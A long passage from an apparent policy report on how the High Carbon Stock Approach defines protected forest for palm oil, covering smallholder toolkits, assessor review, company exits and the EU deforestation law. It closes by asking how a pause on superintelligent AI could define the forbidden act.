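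Even then, GAR's wider expansion stopped only after Forest Peoples Programme filed a formal complaint in October 2014, when GAR was seeking to plant more land in 18 concessions. The RSPO found that GAR had "not got the full consent of the communities", according to a press release carried by Common Dreams (2015). In May 2015 the RSPO's complaints panel barred GAR from acquiring or clearing any more land until it had resolved the complaint, and TFT suspended GAR's membership.

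The veto therefore seems to work when villagers are united and have outside help, and when the company has something to lose. In Liberia, the outside helpers were at home because of Ebola. Most villages in concessions will never get the kind of help that comes from a team of researchers visiting twice in one summer.

The newer rules are supposed to make refusal less dependent on luck, but there is little evidence that they do. At PT Agrolestari Mandiri, the GAR concession described earlier, the company had not finished mapping the villages' land when it completed its forest assessment in 2017. The published totals of completed assessments don't show how many communities refused, or whether the companies then left them alone. Indigenous Planet (2022), in a briefing on the COP26 climate summit, said the method could help to protect indigenous peoples' land, provided that there was "fully independent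 verification and audits".

A successful refusal also limits the company's ability to conserve forest. GAR, TFT and Greenpeace had identified 5,622 hectares of HCS forest in the provisional concession, but only about 541 hectares were inside the area that GAR finally applied for. GAR did not control the other 90 per cent, so it could no longer enforce a conservation plan there.

*Forests first, people second?*, by TFT's founder, Poynton, describes an argument over the same problem involving another TFT member company. An environmental group insisted that the company had an absolute obligation to keep the forest standing, even on land that belonged by custom to the villagers. That obligation would require the company to override the villagers, whose consent it was supposed to respect, or pay them to agree.

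The villagers may look after the forest well. Colchester and colleagues compared satellite maps of the area from 2000 onwards and concluded that, outside the plantation, forest loss and regrowth more or less balanced out. They give no figures, but a stable rotation of fields and fallows should produce that pattern. The government did not recognise the villages' customary rights, so the bigger danger may be that it licenses the land to someone else, as with other forest that a company gives up. The headman of Kenabak Hulu asked, if his people insisted on keeping their land, "can our lands then be protected?"

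## Can small farmers apply the method themselves?

The villagers of Kapuas Hulu had to deal with a company's forest map of their land, but independent smallholders, who grow oil palm on small plots without being tied to one company, usually have no forest map. Any promise about palm oil has to take small farmers into account. Indonesian smallholders of all kinds manage 6.72 million hectares and produce about 40 per cent of the country's palm oil, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia's oil palm smallholders get a boost in bid for sustainability* (2024).

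When Toolkit 2.0 came out in 2017, Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace said it included "adaptations for smallholders", according to Eco-Business' *Industry-NGO coalition releases toolkit for making ‘No Deforestation’ commitments a reality*. Seven years later, at the launch of a separate toolkit for small farmers, he said they had been left behind because they had no method they could use. The later statement fits better with the experience of Aida Greenbury, who helped develop the method while she was head of sustainability at the company Asia Pulp and Paper. In *Smallholders are not the weak link in forest protection*, Greenbury (2026) writes that companies had "staff, consultants, maps and compliance budgets" and that smallholders usually did not.

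### The trouble with four hectares

According to Greenbury, the High Carbon Stock Approach defines independent smallholders as village farmers who rely mainly on family labour and hold between 10 and 15 hectares. That range is presumably meant as a ceiling, because Climate Focus' *Indonesian Palm Oil Smallholders Briefing Paper* (2022) puts the average smallholder plantation at 2 to 5 hectares.

For a family that owns four hectares, a full assessment would involve due diligence, a scoping study, social fieldwork and a forest inventory, which the *HCV-HCSA Manual* treats as separate stages. The 2011 survey aimed for about 25 sample plots in each class near the threshold. On this farm, 25 plots in scrub and 25 in young regenerating forest would cover two and a half of the four hectares.

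The decision tree doesn't suit the farm either. A square farm of this size has no core once assessors remove the 100-metre strip along its edge, so even if trees covered all of it, it would be a low-priority patch unless it joined other forest. A patch with 100 hectares of core would span at least 35 such farms, and any of those families could lower the patch's priority by clearing their part of it.

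Farmers also lose income from the land they conserve. At PT Agrolestari Mandiri, the conservation area, much of it swamp, took up just under 10 per cent of the concession, and the company could spread the loss over everything else it planted. If one of the family's four hectares is regrowth, they lose a quarter of the land they could plant, while a neighbour who cleared all his trees ten years ago loses none. The family also has no spare land to offer in a "give and take" exchange.

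Buyers may respond by dropping small farmers. Greenbury warns that companies may find it too expensive or risky to trace and support thousands of them, and that clearing may then move to places no buyer monitors.

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) ran into a similar problem with High Conservation Value (HCV) areas and made a simplified phone app for smallholder groups. The app depends on maps of where such areas are likely to be. When RSPO published *Applicability of the Simplified High Conservation Value (HCV) Tool for Smallholders*, the maps covered nine countries, and groups elsewhere had to commission a full assessment led by a licensed assessor. RSPO's *Guidance Document on the Simplified High Conservation Value (HCV) Approach for Smallholders* (2022) describes the app as an interim measure until a simplified version combining HCV and HCS was ready.

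### How a village makes its own map

The HCS-HCV Simplified Smallholder Approach Toolkit for Indonesia, launched in June 2024, deals with the problem of size by treating the village as the unit. According to the High Carbon Stock Approach's *Smallholder Toolkit*, the toolkit is a simpler, digital version of the main manual that farmers can use themselves "with some support from local NGOs".

Mongabay describes a six-step process. It starts with preparation and meetings, where villagers hear what the toolkit involves and what they might gain from it. They then map all the forest and other land cover in the village and identify which areas are HCS forest or have high conservation value, such as ancestral land. Finally, they draw up an integrated conservation and land-use plan, the same kind of document a company makes for a concession. The villagers must give free, prior and informed consent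 at every step.

The toolkit relies on what farmers already know about their land, according to Greenbury, who helped write it. A family can say when it last farmed a plot, which the analysts of 2011 had to guess from satellite images. But a family that wants to plant oil palm has a reason to describe young forest as scrub, and without sample plots there are no tree measurements for an outsider to check. There seems to be no published comparison of a village's map with a full assessment of the same land.

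Local knowledge is especially useful for *tembawang*, the forest gardens of the Dayak. Before leaving a plot to regrow, farmers plant it with durian, other fruit trees and spices, and it eventually looks like natural forest from a distance. Tirza Pandelaki heads the Farmers for Forest Protection Foundation (4F), which supports villages that keep their forest. She told Mongabay that tembawang act as a buffer around natural forest, and that 4F hoped to protect existing ones and plant more (*New farmers foundation supports deforestation-free products in Indonesia*, 2023).

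It is less clear how much freedom a village has once it has found HCS forest. The 2023 article calls such areas off limits for clearing, while the 2024 one says a village "might decide" to protect all of them and to punish anyone who breaks its customary forest rules. Both may be true, because a village can refuse to take part, but then it has no plan to show a buyer. The treatment of the imagined hectare of twelve-year regrowth would depend largely on whether the village mapped it as fallow or as forest. The designers did have such land in mind, as High Carbon Stock Approach's *Draft HCS-HCV Simplified Smallholder Approach for Indonesia published for consultation* (2023) mentions farmers who combine oil palm with rubber and home gardens, and who manage forest as part of shifting cultivation.

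### The pilots in West Kalimantan

The Indonesian union of oil palm smallholders, SPKS, led field trials of the method in six villages in West Kalimantan from 2019 to 2023, over an area of 27,000 hectares. The farmers identified 2,727 hectares of ancestral forest that should be protected, about a tenth of the trial area. By the time the toolkit came out, they had mapped and made management plans for only 364 hectares, about 13 per cent of that forest.

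Pandelaki told Mongabay that the trial proved many farmers were "capable of protecting their forests". It did show that villagers could find and map forest with help. It is harder to tell whether the toolkit saved any trees, because the published figures give the hectares identified but not the rates of clearing before and after. At least some of the communities were protecting forest long before the trial. Beatus Pius Onomuo, a Dayak leader in the Sanggau district, said his people had for generations punished those who cut down trees or encroached on the forest.

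Rubber farmers in Pelalawan, on Sumatra, also tried the toolkit. The trial shared a budget of £91,700 with a test of a questionnaire on "nature positive" farming, according to *Capacity Building & Sustainability Projects* by GPSNR, an industry platform for sustainable natural rubber. The High Carbon Stock Approach says the toolkit is suitable only for Indonesia, but it thinks people could easily adapt the core ideas for other crops and countries.

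Some farmers had learned the method earlier with a company's help. Amanah, an association of about 500 independent smallholders in Riau, received training in land mapping and in HCS and HCV methods before it gained Indonesia's national palm oil certificate. Inter Press Service's *UNDP Good Growth Partnership* (2023) reports that Amanah's partners were the agriculture ministry, the UN Development Programme and Asian Agri, one of the five growers behind the Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto. This kind of help can work well for farmers who supply a large company that wants their certified fruit, but most independent farmers can't count on getting it.

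### The union leaves and the farmers' foundation takes over

SPKS was founded in 2006 and has 58,000 members in 18 districts, according to RSPO's *Serikat Petani Kelapa Sawit (SPKS)*. It joined the Steering Group and its executive committee in 2018, as the only smallholder member. Mansuetus Darto, then its secretary-general, said one aim of trying the method was to counter companies that blamed small farmers for deforestation in the companies' own concessions. He suspected that many companies still did not dare to use the method, according to Mongabay.

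The union then resigned, effective 1 December 2023, four days after public consultation on the draft toolkit closed. Its head, Sabarudin, said SPKS would keep using the toolkit but wanted to focus on complying with the EU's deforestation law, according to Eco-Business' *Aida Greenbury steps down from HCSA Foundation board*. Greenbury, who was advising SPKS, left the board of the method's funding body around the same time and said she would spend more time on smallholders.

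The union's reason makes sense, because the EU law adopted in 2023 could prevent SPKS members from selling to Europe, whatever the Steering Group did. The law bans imports of palm oil and certain other goods if they were produced illegally, come from land deforested after 31 December 2020 or can't be traced.

It is unclear how much the toolkit helps with the law. Rosoman said Greenpeace's lawyers in Europe were confident that it provided enough evidence to comply. Eloïse O'Carroll, of the EU's delegation to Indonesia, was more cautious, saying it pointed farmers "in the direction of EUDR readiness" (EUDR is the law's abbreviation). The EU does not accept any outside certificate as proof of compliance, so importers must still make their own checks, though they can use a scheme's data.

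A forest map also covers only part of what the law requires. In 2022 the Indonesian environmental group Madani surveyed independent smallholders in four districts and found that most had trouble tracing their sales because they lacked records. Many had no clear title to their land. Climate Focus reports that smallholders had planted 1.2 million hectares illegally inside the Forest Estate, land the state zones as forest. A farmer there who has cleared no trees since 2020 might still be unable to show that the palm oil is legal.

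SPKS set up the Farmers for Forest Protection Foundation (4F) in August 2023 to raise money for farmers who keep their forest. On 14 May 2026, 4F took full ownership of the toolkit from the High Carbon Stock Approach, which was preparing to close as a membership body. The executive committee had endorsed the transfer in January. Under the agreement, 4F handles enquiries, promotes the toolkit and decides on future changes, and the toolkit stays publicly available, according to the High Carbon Stock Approach's *HCSA and Farmers for Forest Protection Foundation Announce Future Stewardship* (2026).

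An organisation that farmers founded therefore controls the version of the method that farmers use. This should make it easier to fix rules that don't work in a village. It also means 4F can revise the test for forest while raising money for the people who have to pass it. If 4F ever moved the boundary between scrub and young forest, "HCS forest" could again mean different things in different suppliers' policies, as it did before 2016.

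### Who should pay for the trees?

When SPKS tried the method in the six villages, some farmers asked what they would get for not clearing forest. SPKS could estimate the cost of sustainable production, and the table applies its estimates to the four-hectare farm.

| Item | Estimate | Cost for four hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping, data collection and tracing | $13 per hectare | $52 |
| Training in good farming practice | Up to $33 per farmer | $33 |
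| National and RSPO certificates | $230 per hectare | $920 |

Reaching certified markets costs about $1,000 in total, plus $330 per village to explain the certification rules. Most of the $1,000 goes to certification, so a simpler forest map saves a family only a small part of it. These figures exclude the income a family loses from palms it doesn't plant.

The payments so far have been small. In 2024 the New Zealand government gave an initial NZ$24,800, through 4F, to the Dayak villages of Setawar and Gunam, according to Mongabay's *NZ funding helps Indigenous farmers in Indonesia protect forests, boost incomes* (2024). Setawar has about 400 hectares of customary forest and Gunam has 22, so the grant came to about NZ$59 (US$35) per hectare. It was for forest guards, monitoring, help with local forest rules and farm training, not to compensate households for leaving land unplanted. Guards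 need paying because patrolling for illegal loggers is risky and takes time away from farming.

The High Carbon Stock Approach and SPKS had begun looking for a more regular arrangement in mid-2022. The High Carbon Stock Approach's *Smallholder Forest Conservation* reports that farmers in the trials needed incentives to conserve forest over the long term, and that the partners wanted to develop a model of payments and benefits for use in other countries. They worked with researchers at the University of Indonesia, whose book *Farmers for Forest Fund (4F)* (CCSF UI, 2023) examines a scheme to give smallholders financial support in return for protecting forest as a community.

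Nearly everyone involved agrees that farmers should not bear the whole cost, but they disagree about who else should pay. Darto wants markets such as the EU to pay a higher price for deforestation-free palm oil. The Indonesian government has objected that the EU law will hurt smallholders most. The EU and its member states have offered €70 million to help producer countries with tracing, mapping and other technical work. This may help farmers sell their fruit, but it doesn't pay them for keeping the forest. Greenbury thinks that companies, governments, donors and campaign groups should share the cost over many years.

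The case for making buyers pay is that they set the requirement and can advertise the result. But a higher price for palm oil is a poor way to pay farmers for keeping forest, because they earn it on the fruit they sell. A family that cleared all four of its hectares before the end of 2020 would gain more from the higher price than one that still has a hectare of forest.

Paying for each hectare of forest avoids this problem but raises another. A donor who wants to prevent as much clearing as possible will prefer forest that is about to be cleared, and may see little point in paying a village that has punished illegal cutting for generations. To the village, this would reward people who threaten to clear. Past protection doesn't guarantee that the forest is safe, either. A community leader in Sanggau told Greenbury that large companies were encroaching on his people's land, which made it harder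 to keep the forest and still live off their remaining plots.

Payments may not need to be tied to forest. Mongabay cites a 2020 study of an Indonesian anti-poverty programme that gave cash to eligible households. The programme reduced the loss of forest cover in participating villages by an average of 30 per cent, although it was not designed to do so. This suggests that some families clear forest because they need money quickly, and that a government could protect some forest through ordinary welfare payments. Those payments would not make up for the income a family loses by never planting the land.

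Darto also wants legal protection, which only the government can provide, for forest that farmers choose to keep. He told Mongabay that the law would let them replace it with oil palm. In Sekadau, one of the pilot districts, the local government had started identifying customary forests by 2023 and planned to map and legalise them. Without such recognition, a donor could pay a village for years to keep a forest that the village has no secure right to.

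The leader in Sanggau asked for support "until we reach our goals", starting with legal recognition of the forest, and complained that projects had come and gone. 4F returned to Sanggau in February 2026 with Indonesia's national research agency to study how forest conservation relates to healthy crops and to develop a way to sell deforestation-free goods. One of 4F's current grants, $200,000 for work on land rights, incomes and market access in Kalimantan, ends in March 2027, according to Ford Foundation's *Farmers for Forest Protection Foundation* (2025).

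## Who checks the maps, and who looks after the definition now?

Companies that used the High Carbon Stock Approach did not have to show their maps to an independent reviewer until December 2015, almost five years after Golden Agri-Resources (GAR) promised to stop clearing forest. HCSA, the organisation that shares the method's name, first required reviews for its members' own plantations. It extended the rule to their suppliers and investments a year later, and to other users of the method in May 2017. Anyone may use the toolkit, but HCSA recognises an assessment as valid only if the company registers it, sends it for review and publishes it.

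### The chain of checks

A company that wants to plant hires a lead assessor, who must hold a licence from the HCV Network, which runs the older High Conservation Value (HCV) system. The assessor assembles a team and follows the joint manual for the two systems. The 2017 edition, from what was then called the HCV Resource Network, required at least two team members to be registered HCSA practitioners. The team also needed a mapping expert and someone who had worked with villagers.

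The table shows who checks what when the company belongs to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO). It follows RSPO's *Guidance on Conducting Standalone HCSA/ Integrated HCV-HCSA assessments* (2022).

| Subject of the check | Who does it | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Lead assessor | Whether the company has stopped clearing, begun the consent process and so on |
| Assessment report | HCV Network, or HCSA if the report covers only HCS forest | Quality of the report |
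| Application to plant | RSPO secretariat, where RSPO's planting procedure applies | Whether the documents are complete |
| The plantation itself | Certification body | Whether the company is following the assessment and its management plan |

The company pays the person who decides whether it has met the preconditions. The table also shows a gap, because the RSPO secretariat checks only that the paperwork is complete, not whether the negotiated land-use plan keeps the forest that the assessors recommended conserving. In 2022, HCSA was planning its own review of these plans, for members only. Two years later, it still described the new system as "upcoming".

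That leaves a lot to the certification body's auditors. The HCV Resource Network's *High Conservation Value (HCV) Assessor Licensing Scheme (ALS) Progress Report* for 2015 and 2016 found that some of them were poor at judging whether companies had met the HCV rules, because they lacked proper guidance.

### What the reviewers see

Most reports since November 2017 have gone to the HCV Network's Assessor Licensing Scheme. At least two members of its Quality Panel read each report and judge it satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The assessor can revise an unsatisfactory report and has three attempts in all.

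Reports that cover only HCS forest go to HCSA's own peer review. Under HCSA's *Quality Review Process* (2018), the company paid US$3,000 for two or three reviewers, who between them had to know about satellite mapping, forest ecology and community rights. Part of the fee covered administration, so three reviewers would have earned less than $1,000 each. They examined the image classification, the tree measurements, the decision tree and the work with villagers. They had about two weeks for the first round and another two after the company replied.

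These reviewers could not fail an assessment. They published their findings, and the company could publish a response and then say it had completed the review, even if the findings were bad. More than a decade after the method came into use, HCSA (2024) introduced a pass or fail mark and compulsory corrections for serious faults, starting on 15 April 2024.

Both kinds of review normally take place at a desk, though HCSA could ask for a field visit at extra cost. A careful reader can catch a bad calculation this way, such as the misreported significance test in the assessment of PT Agrolestari Mandiri, but will find it much harder to tell whether an analyst has marked young forest as scrub.

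Outsiders see less than the reviewers do, because HCSA removed the appendix of supplementary information before it put a summary report on its website. A critic might therefore be able to read the conclusions and the reviewers' comments but not recalculate the carbon or rerun the patches through the decision tree.

### How often reviewers say no

The licensing scheme received 35 reports in its first two years of reviewing, all of them HCV assessments for oil palm. By the end of 2016 reviewers had passed 28 and failed five, a pass rate of 85 per cent, and two were still under review. Half of the 28 had needed at least one resubmission, so only 14 of the 33 decided reports passed at the first attempt.

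The common faults were fairly basic. Many assessors had consulted too few people or done too little mapping with villagers, so they missed land that communities depended on or held sacred. Maps often had unclear legends or scales, and some reports left out information that the template required.

One assessor's record shows the same pattern of revision. HCV Network's *Jules Crawshaw*, the public record of a formerly licensed assessor with experience in Indonesia and Malaysia, lists 31 completed reports. Three passed on first submission, 20 on the second and eight on the third, and none failed. This could mean that any report gets through if the assessor keeps trying, or equally that reviewers made the assessor fix each report before accepting it.

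Some evidence supports the kinder reading. The HCV Network says that comments from its panel added about 174,000 hectares to the HCV areas in the reports it reviewed, equal to about a sixth of the 1.06 million hectares that companies eventually designated for HCV management. In other cases, better data made the areas smaller. The network counts 313 satisfactory reports in all but does not give the number of failures with that total, so it can't be used to update the early pass rate.

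One assessment that did get sent back was for Nabire Baru, a palm oil company in Indonesian Papua. The RSPO's secretariat commissioned an independent review of the company's application to plant. The reviewers found that the HCV assessment, by a team of university lecturers, was "unsatisfactory" and should be redone, according to Eco-Business' *RSPO accused of letting palm oil firm proceed with dodgy audits*. Campaigners complained that the RSPO had still let the application proceed. The sustainability director of Nabire Baru's parent company, Goodhope, was also a vice-president of the RSPO. He took the finding as proof that he had no influence over the RSPO's staff.

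The Nabire Baru case concerned HCVs, not HCS forest, and it reached the public partly because campaigners were already watching the company. HCSA's reviewers could not reject anything before 2024, so there is no comparable list of failed HCS assessments for those years.

Consultants reviewed the licensing scheme in April 2021. HCV Network's *Independent review of the Assessor Licensing Scheme (ALS)* reports that the scheme had improved both the assessors and their reports, but still needed to become more consistent, faster and more transparent. The consultants took just over three weeks and relied on documents, interviews and a survey, mainly of assessors, reviewers, partner organisations and the network's staff. These people know the scheme best, but most of them have a stake in it. The review does not establish whether the maps matched the forest.

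### Paying for one's own assessment

The more forest an assessor finds, the less land the client can plant, and the client chooses whom to hire next time. This can affect the result even if the assessor is honest. Many stands of young trees could reasonably be classed as forest or not, and an assessor who decided most of the doubtful cases in the client's favour would be hard to catch.

Campaigners had complained about this well before the joint assessments began. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, one assessor had recommended protecting about 50,000 hectares across his reports, while calling the clearance of nearly 470,000 hectares "sustainable". He had therefore recommended protecting slightly less than a tenth of the land. That low share doesn't prove bias, because PT Agrolestari Mandiri's plan also kept about a tenth, and most of that concession was open land. To show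 bias, someone would have to map the same concessions again independently and compare the results.

In *EIA report on weak assessments and audits in RSPO*, the HCV Network acknowledged the wider problem and said that cases like those EIA described helped lead to the licensing scheme. The risk of losing a licence gives assessors a reason to do good work. By the end of 2016, the network had revoked two of the 87 provisional and full licences issued. It had few other ways to deal with poor performance, and three-quarters of the licensed assessors had not submitted a single report, so it had no work from them to judge.

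The reviewers are more independent of the company than the assessor is, because the company does not choose them. HCSA's secretariat picked them from a list and passed on their fees, although the company could object to a reviewer if it gave a reason. The money still comes from the industry. In 2023 the HCV Network received £355,000 from licence fees and report evaluations, more than three times its income from grants. If assessors found the reviews too strict and companies stopped commissioning assessments, the network would lose much of this income. But the RSPO requires the reviews, so a company that wants to certify a new plantation can't easily go elsewhere.

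A simple improvement would be to choose assessors the same way as reviewers. Companies would pay into a common fund, and the HCV Network would assign an assessor to each concession. Companies would probably object that they need people they can work with for months in remote places. The industry would still be paying the assessors, but an assessor would no longer have to please one client to get the next job.

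### A complaint that outlasted the membership

When the earlier checks fail, villagers and campaigners can file a grievance. The best-documented case concerns GAR itself.

In 2018 three Friends of the Earth groups complained to HCSA about GAR's Liberian plantation company, Golden Veroleum Liberia (GVL). They said GVL had destroyed about 1,000 hectares of HCS forest in Sinoe county, including chimpanzee habitat, and had not obtained the communities' proper consent. GVL and GAR confirmed that year that GVL had cleared HCS forest, and GVL stopped development in the county. Greenpeace broke off its partnership with GAR over the case, according to Eco-Business.

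HCSA told GVL to draw up a plan, with deadlines, for repairing the damage and looking for other breaches. The parties finished the plan in June 2022, four years after the complaint. GVL had not fully carried it out when GAR resigned from HCSA in early 2023, as Mongabay's *Conservationists decry palm oil giants' exit from HCSA forest protection group* (2023) reports.

GAR said it would continue to hold GVL to the plan, and that GVL was publishing quarterly progress reports that a third party had verified. It also wanted the RSPO to take the lead, because communities had complained there first, in 2012. A single process would have avoided some duplication, but the complainants had already won their case at HCSA, and the company responsible was now leaving. Danielle van Oijen of Milieudefensie, one of the groups that filed the complaint, said that when things get too hot for companies, "they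 just step away with no consequences".

The case shows that the definition worked as a test. GVL could not argue that the 1,000 hectares were something other than forest, whereas a company could have done so in 2010. HCSA had difficulty getting anyone to restore the trees, because its main sanction against GAR was to withdraw a membership that GAR no longer wanted.

### The RSPO's version

RSPO members adopted a new standard on 15 November 2018 that included the method. From then on, a company had to complete an assessment before any new clearing, whether on an existing plantation or a new one (indicator 7.12.2(b)). A company that isn't clearing anything does not have to map the forest it has already replaced.

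The RSPO judges older clearing by the rules in force at the time. Since November 2005 it has prohibited new plantings that replace primary forest or areas needed to maintain HCVs. A member that cleared a large block of ordinary young regrowth with no HCVs in October 2018 would have broken no RSPO rule on deforestation, but clearing the same trees in December would have been a breach.

A company that clears land without the required assessment must follow the RSPO's Remediation and Compensation Procedure, which requires it to repair the damage where possible and make up for the rest through conservation. It can also lose its certificate or its membership. Losing customers may hurt the company more. Mars, Nestlé and Unilever cancelled contracts with IOI over its 2016 suspension. The RSPO lifted the suspension later that year, after IOI had taken the steps it asked for.

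HCSA members nevertheless had duties that the RSPO did not impose. Gemma Tillack of Rainforest Action Network told Mongabay that HCSA members had to make sure their outside suppliers followed the method, which the RSPO did not require of its members. HCSA also required companies to seek consent for land they had already developed, while the RSPO required it only for new development. For a company like GAR, which buys palm oil from many other growers, the supplier requirement could affect more forest than the rules for its own land.

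The RSPO has since changed the definition in its standard too. Its 2022 guidance defined HCS forest as forest identified with the HCSA toolkit, so the definition depended entirely on another organisation's document. RSPO members adopted a revised standard in 2024, and Greenpeace accused the RSPO of weakening its protection of forests. The RSPO replied that the new definition "emphasises proxies, such as above-ground and below-ground carbon storage" and refers explicitly to the joint manual, which contains the main parts of the toolkit.

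That emphasis is odd, since the 2016 agreement had moved away from defining HCS forest by its carbon. Counting roots would also change what the familiar thresholds mean, because scrub with 27 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground might well hold more than 35 with its roots included.

The change may make little difference for now, because an assessor who follows the joint manual still sorts land by its vegetation. The RSPO describes the revision as a refinement and says that deforestation remains a key criterion. But the 2022 definition gave companies no way to argue about carbon, and the new wording might. If a stand of young trees counted as forest on an assessor's map but not by a carbon estimate, or the reverse, the company would have a reason to prefer whichever method let it clear more land.

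### Why the companies left

Wilmar, the world's largest palm oil trader, resigned from HCSA on 2 April 2020, according to Mongabay (2020). Four other large companies followed.

| Company | When it left | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmar | April 2020 | Poor governance and finances |
| Sime Darby Plantation | Later in 2020 | Budget cuts during the pandemic |
| IOI | January 2023 | Needed its staff and money for climate targets |
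| GAR | Early 2023 | Overlap with the RSPO |
| Nestlé | By December 2023 | No separate reason reported |

Wilmar left HCSA after a long dispute. It had become co-chair alongside Greenpeace in 2017 and stepped down a year later, after Greenpeace objected that Wilmar was not applying the method throughout its supply chain. Wilmar said the objection had not followed due process and that HCSA had still not settled it. It also said HCSA was in debt and had lacked a treasurer since Wilmar gave up the post.

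Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace replied that the review of the objection was only days from completion and that Wilmar was leaving because it didn't want to be held to its commitments. Eco-Business' *Palm oil giant Wilmar quits High Carbon Stock Approach citing governance issues* reports both accounts, which are compatible. Wilmar may have wanted to avoid an unwelcome verdict, but it was also reasonable to object to a process in which its fiercest critic was the other co-chair.

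Sime Darby Plantation's head of sustainability was blunter, saying that HCSA "wasn't considered high priority" when the company reviewed its spending, according to Eco-Business' *Sime Darby Plantation cites budget concerns*. He added that the company might come back when things improved.

IOI gave the most revealing explanation. Its spokeswoman cited the company's climate targets, but also told Mongabay, "As we have completed all our new land developments, we don't see the benefit". A company that is expanding needs an agreed way to decide what it may clear. Once it has planted everything it intends to, it still has forest to look after, but membership mostly brings fees and reports. Campaigners more or less wanted companies to stop expanding, and an organisation that depends on membership fees will lose members as they do. Rosoman said in 2023 that HCSA was moving to a model that relied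 less on those fees.

GAR was partly right about the overlap, since the RSPO had by then built the method into its own procedures. Anita Neville, GAR's sustainability chief, said the company still supported the method and had conserved 79,000 hectares of HCV and HCS land. GAR published an annual account of its supply chain, which an outside firm checked.

The campaigner Rosoman said GAR needed to provide maps of the forest in its concessions to prove that the forest was "actually being protected as it claims". HCSA members had to report on their progress, but former members did not. The organisation also planned to monitor members' conservation areas through a satellite platform. IOI answered that RSPO auditors already had maps of its concessions, but those maps show the boundaries of the company's land, not the forest it has promised to keep.

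None of the companies announced a return to clearing forest, and the four growers said they would keep using the method. Adrian Choo, then HCSA's director, said membership normally varied between 25 and 30. But those that left included the company that had first asked what HCS forest meant and the customer whose sourcing guidelines had introduced the phrase.

### A toolkit in search of an owner

In December 2020, HCSA announced a charitable foundation in the Netherlands, with subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, to give itself a more permanent legal form. Choo stepped down in February 2024 after little more than a year, and Jesús Cordero, who had been in charge of development, took over. HCSA's news page lists only one item between the launch of the smallholder toolkit in June 2024 and its announcement of 14 May 2026.

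When it announced the handover of the smallholder toolkit to the farmers' foundation 4F, the High Carbon Stock Approach (HCSA) also said that it was preparing "to conclude its operations as a membership body". It gave no date or reason. Under that wording, the Dutch foundation could continue in some form without members. HCSA did not name anyone to take over the main toolkit, and it does not appear to have published anything about its future since.

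The toolkit won't disappear, because anyone can download it and the joint manual draws on it. But assessors in the field will still need answers to questions such as how old an image may be or how many plots a difficult patch of scrub requires. HCSA used to issue notes on such points. It also trained and registered practitioners, reviewed the assessments that covered only HCS forest, and heard complaints. Nobody has said publicly who will do this work, or what will happen to open grievances.

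The HCV Network is the most likely organisation to take over the definition. It already licenses the lead assessors, reviews the joint reports and publishes the joint manual, which it revised with HCSA's secretariat in 2023. In 2024 it published 29 joint reports covering about 257,000 hectares, according to its report to the RSPO, so people still use the method a good deal. The two organisations signed a five-year cooperation agreement in September 2020, which would have expired in September 2025 unless they renewed it.

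The RSPO is another candidate to look after the definition, or possibly a competitor. In its *Call for Proposal* (2026), the RSPO sought someone to field-test its own HCV-HCS method for certifying whole districts or provinces at once. The RSPO has a definition in its standard and is developing this regional method, the HCV Network has the manual, and 4F has the version for Indonesian smallholders.

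Assessors already found the instructions confusing while HCSA was fully active. Ninil Jannah, a licensed assessor, complained that they were "scattered across multiple documents", some from the HCV Network and some from HCSA, published in different years. If each organisation now revises its own part, the definition could split again as it did before 2016, this time because no one is responsible for keeping the versions consistent.

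### Europe's definition of forest

Rosoman warned in 2023 that companies which left voluntary schemes were inviting governments to regulate them. The European Union had by then agreed its Deforestation Regulation, which companies can't opt out of, although they can sell their palm oil outside the EU.

The regulation defines forest in almost the same words as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), with the same thresholds for area, height and canopy. Both definitions include young trees that can reach those thresholds and exclude farmland. The test for an importer is whether farming replaced forest after the cut-off date of 31 December 2020.

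EU legislators have postponed the start twice. Under an amendment from December 2025, the rules apply from 30 December 2026 to large and medium-sized companies and from 30 June 2027 to most small ones. The delays did not move the cut-off date, so a company that cleared forest in 2022 has more time to sell oil from that land but cannot legally sell it once the rules apply.

Suppose a family farmed five hectares of a Kalimantan concession, then left the land for good five years ago. The saplings are now three metres tall and shade about a fifth of the ground. The land holds roughly 20 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and the soil is not peat. An HCSA assessor would class it as scrub, so the company could plant it if the village agreed. Under the EU regulation it is forest, because the saplings will grow past five metres and nobody farms there any more. If the company planted oil palm on it in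 2027, importers could not sell the oil in Europe.

If the family meant to come back and grow rice, the answers would differ less, because the plot would count as farmland under the regulation and as the family's own land under the method.

The rules also differ on land that both treat as forest. The decision tree may let a company clear an isolated 16-hectare patch of young regenerating forest, or exchange it for a larger area of restoration elsewhere. The EU regulation has no low-priority class. Every patch larger than half a hectare counts, and restoring a larger area nearby does not make up for clearing one.

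The method is stricter than the EU's rules in other ways. It comes with a ban on planting on peat, even treeless peat, and with protection for HCV areas that are not forest. The RSPO's cut-off for HCS forest is also two years earlier, so a member that cleared such forest in 2019 without an assessment would have broken the RSPO's rules but could still sell the palm oil under the EU's.

The RSPO says its certification is "closely aligned" with the regulation, which is fair as a description of the aim. But a company could follow the method correctly and still be unable to sell to Europe. At PT Agrolestari Mandiri, the decision tree classed 382 hectares of small forest patches as available for development. If GAR cleared any of this land for oil palm after 2020, and it was not farmland, European importers would have to refuse the oil from it.

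## What would count as the forbidden act in a pause on AI?

People who want companies to stop building more powerful AI have to say exactly what is off limits, much as Golden Agri-Resources (GAR) asked in 2010 exactly which forest was off limits. AI companies train new models, train old ones further, test them, run them for customers and use them to write code for the next ones. A pause could cover any or all of these activities.

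A line for AI would have to meet the same requirements as the forest line. A manager must be able to tell before a project starts whether it would cross the line, and outsiders must be able to check afterwards. The line must also match the actual danger, and someone must be able to change it if it is wrong. Most of the lines that lawmakers and companies have drawn so far let a company that crosses them continue if it publishes documents or adds safeguards.

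### Banning superintelligence by name

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. A note under the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Almost 65,000 people have signed the statement, according to its organiser, the Future of Life Institute.

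That is a reasonable description of what the signatories fear, but a manager could not use it to decide whether to start a training run, because nobody can compare a model with all humans until the model exists. Even then, a company could point to a few tasks its model still does badly and dispute whether the rest amount to "essentially all". It is also unclear when development begins. According to the note, many leading companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence, so every model they train might count as a step towards it.

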